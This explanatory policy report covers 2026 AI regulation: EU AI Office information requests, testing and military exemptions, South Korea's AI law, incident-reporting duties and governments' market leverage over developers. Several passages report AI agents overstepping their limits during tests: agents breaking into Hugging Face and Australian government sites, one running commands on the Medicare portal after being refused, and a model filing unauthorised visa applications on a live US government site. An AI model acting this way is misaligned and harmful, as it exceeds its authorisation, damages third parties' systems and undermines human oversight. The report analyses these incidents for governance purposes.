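The AI Office could enforce the duties on model providers from 2 August 2026. By then, agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had intruded into three organisations' systems, also during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the news became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

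The EU's AI Office sent its first letters requesting information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, dates the letters to 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the letters on 26 August.

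One set of questions in the letters covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Mondaq reports that the copyright and training data questions alone went to more than 30 companies, all of which had failed to publish a training summary and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. If so, most of the letters had little to do with catastrophic risk.

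Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, though it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Mondaq describes requests about models as binding and says a company can be fined for ignoring one. The mild title therefore probably gives developers little protection.

Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the letters on 1 September without naming the recipients. In October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the scientific panel that advises the AI Office and discussed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

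Virkkunen said that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

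In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Some earlier headlines had overstated these requests by calling them an investigation. In its first four months with enforcement powers over models, the Commission had publicly used only the first of the four powers and had fined nobody.

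### Models under test and military models

The Act is hard to apply to the summer's incidents because they happened during tests, and it exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach, with some arguing that it covers only models already on sale.

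A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing. The Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On this account, developers would have to take every precaution against an escape while the rules did not yet apply. A developer might learn only afterwards that the law had covered its test.

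Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models as well as from their use. This argument seems stronger, because it relies on a duty these companies already have and does not depend on where an agent ended up. But the Commission has not opened proceedings, so no court has been able to rule on either argument.

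The same dispute affects testing by regulators. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) said in August that the Commission could evaluate models before their release. By the official's account, it is doubtful that the Commission could evaluate a model that has stayed inside the laboratory.

Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation involved is public or private. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army must still meet its duties for the civilian use. But if a company builds a system only for an armed force or an intelligence service, the AI Office cannot use the Act to question how that system performs.

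South Korea's law similarly excludes AI developed and used solely for defence or national security. These exclusions are understandable, since governments will not let a market regulator examine their weapons, but they leave out some of the customers most likely to want a model that is good at hacking. Schwab and colleagues also left this area out of their mapping, so their figures may omit existing military rules.

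### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The safety unit is less than half the size of Britain's AISI, which has no laws to enforce. The unit's staff have to draft questions, assess replies from well-funded legal teams and prepare decisions that could end up in court.

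The office can call on outsiders for some of this work. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It has also contracted METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, to help it develop methods for assessing loss of control. This is one of five contracts, each on a different systemic risk. Schwab and colleagues add that METR tests unreleased models under voluntary arrangements with developers. That experience is useful to the office, but METR needs developers' goodwill for the rest of its work and could lose it if its findings support a fine.

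The Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. Until then, it may not be able to make full use of its right to evaluate models under Article 92. The right still improves on the situation in spring 2026, when the Commission depended on developers to offer access. According to the radio station KFGO, a spokesperson said in May that OpenAI had volunteered access to its new model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The Decoder reported that the Commission had not yet decided which EU body would receive OpenAI's model.

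### South Korea's law

South Korea's National Assembly passed its Framework Act on AI in December 2024. The law took effect on 22 January 2026 and is the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's, according to Choi, Ko and colleagues. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, shows that the law regulates some uses of AI, such as assessing school pupils, because of their potential impact. The law also adds a safety duty for the most capable models, which applies above a compute threshold.

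Article 30 of the Act does not oblige developers to evaluate their models, though Schwab and colleagues' account of it is inconsistent. In the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, Article 30 concerns "support for" verification and certification, while the headings of Articles 31 and 32 both begin with "obligation". According to a guide from Chambers, a legal publisher, certification is among the government's tasks, and the science minister may support organisations that seek it voluntarily.

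Articles 31 and 32 of the Korean law impose transparency and safety obligations. Schwab and colleagues describe the safety obligation as a duty to assess and manage risks. A developer may well test its model to meet this duty, but it is less specific than Article 55 of the European Act, which requires adversarial testing. The Korean law refers to areas such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability, but does not name catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control.

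| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations; the developer may rebut the presumption | 10²⁶ operations, plus tests of technical level and risk |
| Local representative | Providers based outside the EU | Foreign companies above certain thresholds |
| Duty to evaluate a model | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No |
| Duty to assess and manage risks | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, for models that meet the threshold and tests |
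| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won |
| Fines possible from | August 2026 | After a one-year grace period |

South Korea can fine a company that fails to appoint a representative, disobeys a corrective order or refuses an inspection, according to Cooley (2026), a law firm. The science ministry has said it will wait a year before imposing fines, so the first could come in early 2027 at the soonest. The Act as passed caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That amount is negligible for a frontier developer, so compliance depends more on the company's concern for its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with the government than on the penalty.

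The government was also slow to prepare. The Act required several lower-level laws and new bodies before January 2026, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* judges that the work done in 2025 was insufficient.

### Do EU rules change models elsewhere?

If a developer sells one version of a model everywhere, a European safety rule could protect people in Kenya or Brazil at no cost to their governments. This happened to some extent with data protection. To comply with EU law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries.

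Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing views on whether developers will again apply EU rules worldwide. Christoph (2026) argues that AI rules are easier to divide by market, because a developer can leave the model unchanged and vary the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the EU's requirements eventually force changes to the model itself and arrive early enough. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the code of practice already apply to the model, so customising them for each market would cost too much and signatories will adopt them worldwide.

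Anton Leicht opposes using European law in this way, but he shares part of Iradukunda's premise. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he considers it infeasible to develop wholly separate AI products for one market. If so, a condition for entering an important market can amount to a rule about development.

Which view is right depends on the duty. Technical documentation and copyright policies can differ by market. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the change affects every copy of the model. Stronger protection against theft also benefits everyone, because a thief can use a stolen model anywhere. Filters may or may not protect customers elsewhere, because a company can switch them off outside the EU. An AI institute could check this cheaply by sending the same requests from accounts in several countries and comparing the refusals. This would show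 whether customers outside the EU get weaker safeguards, though it would not reveal changes made in training.

A developer can also avoid the rules by keeping a model out of the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about data protection, so it is weak evidence about the AI Act, but it shows that a large developer will forgo some European customers. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public everywhere, and the EU had to negotiate for access. A law that depends on market entry gives regulators little power over a model that is not on the market.

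The US government can also limit European access. Its directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, including those in the EU. Anthropic's hearing before a European Parliament committee on 14 July dealt with American control over access to frontier models, as White reported for the professional association IAPP. European officials therefore must enforce the Act against companies whose home government can cut off access to their models.

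The US may also retaliate through trade. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. Leicht thinks substantial enforcement is unrealistic for this reason. He accepts that the code's safety chapter is an effective tool, but predicts that developers will enlist the US government to get around any requirement they find too annoying. South Korea faces less risk of retaliation while its fines are so small. The US International Trade Administration tells American companies that the Korean law brings both opportunities and new compliance requirements.

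The Commission's first four months do not show whether Leicht is right. It questioned American companies and reportedly kept planning proceedings despite Trump's complaints, so American pressure has not stopped enforcement altogether. But Leicht's prediction concerns rules that become burdensome, and answering a letter takes a developer little effort. An order to change a model or take it off the European market would test the prediction better.

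## Learning of incidents and responding to them

The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents because both companies had told it about them. A government that does not know about an incident cannot demand records, repair the affected systems or warn others. Developers are often the first to know when a model misbehaves, so governments need to require them to report it.

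### The four parts of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: an addressee that receives the report, a trigger that obliges someone to make it, a period in which to make it, and a consequence if no report arrives. If any part is missing, a government cannot enforce the duty in practice. If a law sets no period, for example, a company is never clearly late. The EU's data protection law has all four parts. Companies must report a data breach to a named authority within 72 hours and can be fined if they don't.

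The trigger is probably the hardest part to draft. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes grave harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. Lawmakers have to decide how grave the harm must be and whether to include near misses, which could easily have caused harm but did not.

In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found 27 operative provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany rely on EU law.

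Only three of the 27 provisions have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU AI Act: Article 73 and a provision added by the Digital Omnibus under which some providers report directly to the AI Office. The third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report adverse events involving generative AI. It applies only within the judiciary, so one part of the state reports to another.

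Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and they risk a fine if they do not. The article sets no fixed deadline, but the code of practice adds a staged timetable for companies that have signed it.

Outside the EU, no model provider in the study has a binding duty to report serious incidents. A Brazilian bill would create one, but it has been before the legislature for more than three years. British and Australian guidance asks developers to have reporting procedures without specifying what should trigger them. South Korea's AI law creates no reporting channel, although the government has consulted on a draft notification that may partly fill the gap.

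### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model without the safeguards it usually applies to its public models, and had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent then turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). The portal refused some requests, but the agent found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page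 without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file.

In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Government systems did not detect the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

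OpenAI discovered the breach when it reviewed billions of past runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline about half an hour later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and Albanese made it public on 24 September.

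| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email to the Australian Signals Directorate | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Directorate to the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 |
| Prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

The first two stages add up to 83 days. The dates usually given for access and notice, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart because the first is in American time and the second in Australian time. OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August, in which case it waited more than 29 days to give notice.

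Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Albanese had named four sites, including the Medicare portal, when he first announced the breach.

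According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that staff contacted technical staff rather than ministers because they had treated the breach as a technical matter. OpenAI now notifies the affected organisation even when it does not fully understand what happened. It also monitors models in real time during training tests, which Kwon said enabled it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. He told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

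### What a reporting duty would have changed

No Australian law obliged OpenAI to report the breach as an AI incident. The company chose to report it and decided whom to tell and when. The delay damaged its reputation, but Australia had no penalty for reporting an AI incident late.

If Australia had had its own version of Article 55, OpenAI would have reported to an office that deals with AI developers, rather than to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The directorate and the prime minister might have heard sooner. OpenAI would also have struggled to defend 29 days as "without undue delay", though a fixed deadline would have left less to argue about.

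Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how the law defines a reportable one. Ministers described the effect of the Medicare breach as minor, so OpenAI could have argued that it was not a serious incident. The breach also happened during testing, and lawyers dispute how far the EU Act applies at that stage. In California, officials said that even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

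A reporting duty alone would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the incident. Finding it sooner would have required better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia. An EU-style duty also would not have guaranteed an independent account of what went wrong because, as GovAI notes, the EU does not require an outside investigation.

The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Under two of them, it will consider requiring incident reports within set times and creating a criminal offence, which could apply to developers that fail to take reasonable measures to stop a model from causing harm. On 10 November, the government announced that frontier developers operating in Australia would have to report incidents "promptly" and allow independent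 evaluation. A new regulator would enforce both requirements. Unless the law defines "promptly", the term will have the same weakness as "without undue delay".

An Australian parliamentary committee has since recommended clear deadlines (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026). It also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still punish a company based on evidence they gather themselves. India's guidelines go further and propose a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. The Australian approach seems better for serious incidents, because the government could still punish a company for not reporting. None of the Australian proposals is law yet, and the government expects to legislate in 2027.

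### Borrowed channels in India, South Korea and Israel

Some governments take reports of AI incidents through channels they built for other problems. This saves time, because the regulator already has powers over the organisations that report to it. But these channels usually keep their original criteria for what must be reported, and most of the ones that Schwab and colleagues found rest on guidance rather than binding law.

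| Country | Channel | Example it could catch | Example it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Cyber-incident reports within six hours | An AI-assisted break-in that the victim notices | A chatbot that helps someone design a pathogen |
| South Korea | Financial companies' reports to their supervisor | A faulty AI system that could disrupt several banks | The same fault in hospitals |
| Israel | Financial-crime reports | A payment obtained with a deepfake | An agent that breaks into a network without moving money |

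India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations must report within six hours. The Indian provisions place no duty on the company that built the model. Of the three channels, only India's could have covered the Medicare breach, but its deadline would have been of little use because Services Australia did not know about the attack until it read the email in September, although OpenAI knew by 12 August.

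South Korea's guidelines ask financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has occurred or may occur. This covers some near misses, whereas under the EU's code of practice the provider first judges whether a near miss seriously undermines its safety case for the model. But the Korean guidelines are voluntary and set no fixed reporting deadline or penalty.

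Israel's anti-money-laundering authority now instructs banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion, whether in their own dealings or a customer's conduct. The authority can separate the AI-related reports from the rest, which helps it see how criminals' methods are changing. But a bank would have no reason to file a report if its AI system wrongly refused thousands of loans, because nobody would suspect a crime.

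### Why nobody combines the reports

Each reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues studied requires one organisation to report on its own model, service or sector. They found no body responsible for combining reports across companies, probably because governments attach these duties to existing relationships between regulators and companies, and a regulator's mandate usually stops at the edge of its sector. A combined record would also require companies to classify incidents in the same way and share details that they or their customers want to keep secret.

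The EU comes closest because providers of the most capable models report to a single office, but the law does not require that office to compare their reports. South Korea's financial supervisor is supposed to understand the full range of models used by the companies it supervises, but it covers only the financial sector and relies on voluntary reports. The problem appears widespread. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

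When incidents are reported separately, a fault they share can go unnoticed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but each organisation learns mainly about its own case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case Anthropic disclosed in October, in which one of its models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after a practice form failed to load. In both the visa and Medicare cases, an agent met an obstacle during a test and used a government website in a way nobody had authorised. A body that received reports from both companies could ask whether their training methods encourage this behaviour.

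Reporting thresholds make patterns across developers harder to see. If ten developers each have five incidents of the same kind, all too minor to report, regulators hear about none of the 50. A government could ask for periodic summaries of minor incidents, which would take developers less work than a full report on each one.

The United States may be the first to assemble a combined record of incidents. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that a senior defence official is designing the process. Other states would then need American cooperation to see most of what leading developers report, unless they imposed their own reporting duties on developers.

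### The UK's plans

On 12 October 2026 the British government announced that it would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that ministers planned to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that Narayan, the AI minister, cited the Australian breach and said it seemed "likely, if not inevitable" that attackers would also breach British cyber defences. A binding duty to report near misses would go further than any law in Schwab and colleagues' study.

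The announcement did not create such a duty. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that it contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She warned that incident reporting might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that these operators already face wider reporting requirements under other changes to the bill. If Polo is right, in a British version of the Medicare case the duty to report would fall on the agency that had not noticed the breach, and the developer that knew about it would not have to report it.

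On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. It plans to consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Even if ministers extend incident reporting to AI developers, a cyber law may not cover failures that involve no intrusion, such as a model giving effective advice on making a weapon.

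Political pressure has grown since then. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting as one of its ten gaps and noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure. Later that month Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that developers should have to report incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those reports came from public and private organisations, so the centre can learn about attacks without a new reporting duty. It has no comparable source for incidents in developers' tests, and at the end of November British law still did not require developers to report them.

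## AI adoption, dependence and the cost of refusing a model

A government that wants a foreign developer to report incidents or change a model can threaten to shut the developer out of its market. The strength of this threat depends on AI adoption. A country that uses the model heavily is a valuable customer, but its government will also hesitate to carry out the threat.

### Adoption in ten countries

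Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The company starts from anonymised records of activity on its own software and adjusts them for internet access, population and the market shares of devices and operating systems. The table lists these estimates alongside the duties each country places on developers of general-purpose models.

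| Country | Adoption, first quarter of 2026 | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | None |
| Singapore | 63.4% | No duty to test; the government publishes testing methods |
| France | 47.8% | EU AI Act |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | None specific to general-purpose models |
| South Korea | 37.1% | National AI law, in force since January 2026 |
| Germany | 31.1% | EU AI Act |
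| Japan | 22.5% | Guidance only |
| Brazil | 19.1% | Bill pending |
| India | 17.6% | Guidelines only |
| Kenya | 8.7% | Bill pending |

AI adoption kept rising in the second quarter, reaching 73.3% in the UAE, 64.3% in Singapore and 49.6% in France, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). The world average reached 18.8%. The gap between wealthy and developing countries widened to 12.6 percentage points, which Microsoft attributes to poor access to electricity, the internet and digital training.

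Microsoft has a commercial interest in these numbers, because it sells AI tools to governments and ranks countries on what it calls a leaderboard. In Abu Dhabi alone, 35,000 government employees have access to its Copilot assistant, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). This does not make the estimates wrong, but Microsoft benefits when a ministry buys more of its software to climb the ranking.

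The estimates are weakest for poor countries. Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). Nigeria's figure of 10.1% is probably one of these averages, because eleven other West African countries have exactly the same figure.

*Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares Microsoft's much lower estimate of AI use in Kenya with a survey in which 97.5% of online Kenyan adults had used an AI tool in the past month. Both figures could be right only if about 9% of working-age Kenyans were online, which is hard to believe when Microsoft puts internet access across the developing world at about 66%. The survey may overstate use if keen AI users are more likely to answer online surveys. Microsoft may miss people who go online only by phone, because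 it has to scale up its data to cover mobile use. Its method also leaves out some newer AI services. Microsoft plans to widen the method in the next edition and expects China's figure in particular to rise, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

There is no clear relationship between these countries' adoption rates and their AI laws. The two countries with the highest adoption have no binding duties on developers, and neither do the four with the lowest. Average adoption is 38.7% in the three countries with binding duties and 34.8% in the other seven. Without the UAE and Singapore, the second average falls to 22.0%, so the size of the difference depends largely on two small, rich countries. France and Germany apply the same AI Act, but their adoption rates differ by almost 17 percentage points.

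Wealth probably explains more of the difference in AI adoption between countries than law does. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's method of measuring adoption, found a strong correlation between adoption and GDP across 147 economies. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) also points to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use in the leading countries.

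The timing further weakens the comparison. Neither the EU nor South Korea had begun to enforce its rules with fines in the first quarter, so the figures cannot show whether enforcement drives users or developers away. South Korea's adoption rose by 6.4 points around the time its law took effect, the largest increase of any economy in Microsoft's table. The law did not stop people from using AI, but the increase is no evidence that it helped, because Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in Asia to models that work better in local languages.

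### What a country gains and risks by adopting AI

A high adoption rate does not by itself make a country an important market, because developers care about how many customers they have and how much those customers pay. India has roughly a billion people of working age, so its adoption rate of 17.6% would mean about 175 million users. The UAE's rate of 70.1% would mean perhaps six or seven million. The UAE can make up some of the difference through large government contracts, and many Indian users may pay nothing.

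Adoption also trains people. The UAE plans to teach 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents and 22,000 teachers to use AI in their lessons. Some of them will learn where models fail, and a regulator or AI institute could later hire the best of them. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that Britain and Canada should focus on using AI widely instead of building the largest models. It proposes that they buy AI jointly to gain more bargaining power.

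How disruptive it is to lose a model depends on what people use it for. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes can switch to another in a minute. The UAE wants AI agents to deliver half of its federal services within two years. A ministry that had connected agents to its records would have to rebuild those connections and retrain its staff if it lost the model. Chatham House warns in a paper on sovereign AI that such dependence can build up unnoticed through data formats, staff skills and APIs, the interfaces other software uses to call a model. Microsoft's measure does not capture this dependence, because it counts someone who asked one question the same as someone whose job depends on the model.

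A lost model could also be harder to replace in poorer countries, where a student without a good teacher nearby may have no substitute. According to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), people in wealthy countries mostly use AI to look for information and recommendations, while learning and gaining new skills stand out as uses in developing countries.

How much a country loses also depends on how good the next-best model is. The RUSI commentary argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for nearly all civilian work, from factories to hospitals. If so, a country could refuse the best model and lose little. Anton Leicht is more worried about delay. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he argued that a country that gets the best models a few months early could register patents first, build better products and use the results to improve again. He concedes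 that a few months matter little while a new product takes 24 months to reach the market. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly companies can turn a better model into better products. For now, the RUSI view seems more convincing for most of the economy, but less so for cybersecurity, where an attacker can use a new ability the same day.

### Access to restricted models in 2026

Cybersecurity is also where most governments first found a leading model out of reach. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. According to Chatham House, the programme had 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. US government agencies also had access. Besides admitting AISI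 and making the EU an offer, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. A briefing does not let those who receive it use the model to search their own software for flaws.

OpenAI was somewhat more open with its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It decided to give the European Commission access and offered "trusted access" to cybersecurity teams whose credentials it had verified, so a bank or hospital network in a country without a government agreement could still apply.

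Countries outside these arrangements were still partly protected. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. But an American company has little reason to check a tax system that only one country uses. That country has to find the flaws itself with weaker tools, and attackers may obtain a similar model first.

No law determined who received Mythos Preview, so Anthropic chose. The two outsiders that did best were the UK, which has a well-regarded testing institute, and the EU, which has a large market and binding law. This fits the idea that a government gets access when it has something the developer wants, though two cases cannot prove it.

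The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the US government could override a developer's choice of customers. Users abroad lost access to both models until the government lifted the controls, though they could presumably go back to Anthropic's older models.

The order was aimed at foreigners, and American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign ones. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* described the order days later as the US halting a release, which is accurate about its effect but not its target. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off everyone else while American customers keep working. Foreign users would then lose powerful allies, the American companies that had also wanted the models back.

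Leicht thinks Washington acted because it feared that someone would break Fable's safeguards and misuse its hacking abilities. If he is right, the same security concern could apply to each stronger model that follows. At a meeting in Ottawa the same month, a policy adviser told the audience that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development.

### A threat to close the market

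A simple model helps to show when a state's threat to refuse a model could work. All the figures are illustrative. A developer earns R = $20 billion a year, and a government demands a safety measure that would cost the developer C = $1 billion a year. If the developer refuses, the government says it will ban the model, and the developer would lose s, the share of its revenue that comes from that market. Let p be the probability, in the developer's view, that the government will carry out the threat. A developer that cares only about money complies if

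p × s × R > C.

A state that accounts for 2% of the developer's revenue can threaten a loss of 0.02 × $20 billion = $0.4 billion. Complying would cost $1 billion, so the developer would leave even if it were certain that the ban would follow. A group of states with 30% of revenue can threaten a loss of $6 billion, and the developer complies if p, the probability it assigns to the ban, is more than one-sixth, or about 17%. No threat can work below 5% of revenue, because the loss would be less than the cost of compliance.

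A fine would be less effective than a ban here because the AI Act's 3% maximum comes to $0.6 billion for this developer, which is less than one year's compliance cost.

Whether a developer believes a group of states will carry out its threat to ban a model depends on what the group would lose and gain. A ban would interrupt work, impose the cost of moving to another model, and anger voters and companies. It would also protect the group from the model's dangers and keep the group credible in later disputes. The group will ban the model only if these gains outweigh the losses.

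The developer can estimate D but can only guess at H. Suppose it thinks that every value of H between zero and $12 billion is equally likely. For any D in that range, in billions of dollars, the probability of a ban is

p = 1 − D/12.

If the ban would cost the group $6 billion, p is one-half, and the developer expects to lose half of its $6 billion in revenue, or $3 billion, so it complies. If the ban would cost the group $11 billion, p falls to one-twelfth and the expected loss to $0.5 billion, so the developer refuses. The revenue at stake is the same in both cases, so the group's bargaining position is weaker only because it has become more dependent.

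Adoption usually raises the revenue at stake and the group's own loss together. The next table assumes that they are always equal.

| Revenue at stake, and the group's own loss | Probability of a ban | Developer's expected loss | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 92% | $0.92 billion | No |
| $3 billion | 75% | $2.25 billion | Yes |
| $6 billion | 50% | $3 billion | Yes |
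| $9 billion | 25% | $2.25 billion | Yes |
| $11 billion | 8% | $0.92 billion | No |

A group can credibly threaten to refuse the model only if it can do without it, and the threat carries little weight if the group hardly uses the model. On these assumptions the threat is strongest at $6 billion. Customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it, so D may exceed the revenue, and the threat would then start to weaken at a lower figure. Heavier use could also strengthen the threat, because exposing more people to the model's dangers would give the group more reason to hold firm.

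The model leaves out other developers. If a rival meets the safety demand, customers can switch to it. This reduces D, and the first developer may never win those customers back. If all the leading developers refuse the demand together, D is much larger. The model treats the group as one actor, though each member would prefer that the others bear the losses from a ban. It also leaves out the US government, which could punish the group on a developer's behalf.

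A government can improve its position before any dispute by reducing D, for instance by having another model ready. Only some of the responses to dependence that governments have tried or considered reduce D.

### The UAE's bargain with the United States

The UAE has accepted a high D and relies on staying on good terms with its supplier. According to Chatham House, it was the first international partner in Stargate, an American project to build huge AI data centres. It gave up aiming for full technological independence and received a large infrastructure investment and access to advanced models. In return it could offer capital, energy and a useful geopolitical position. OpenAI has also offered the UAE nationwide access to its chatbot through a programme for partner countries.

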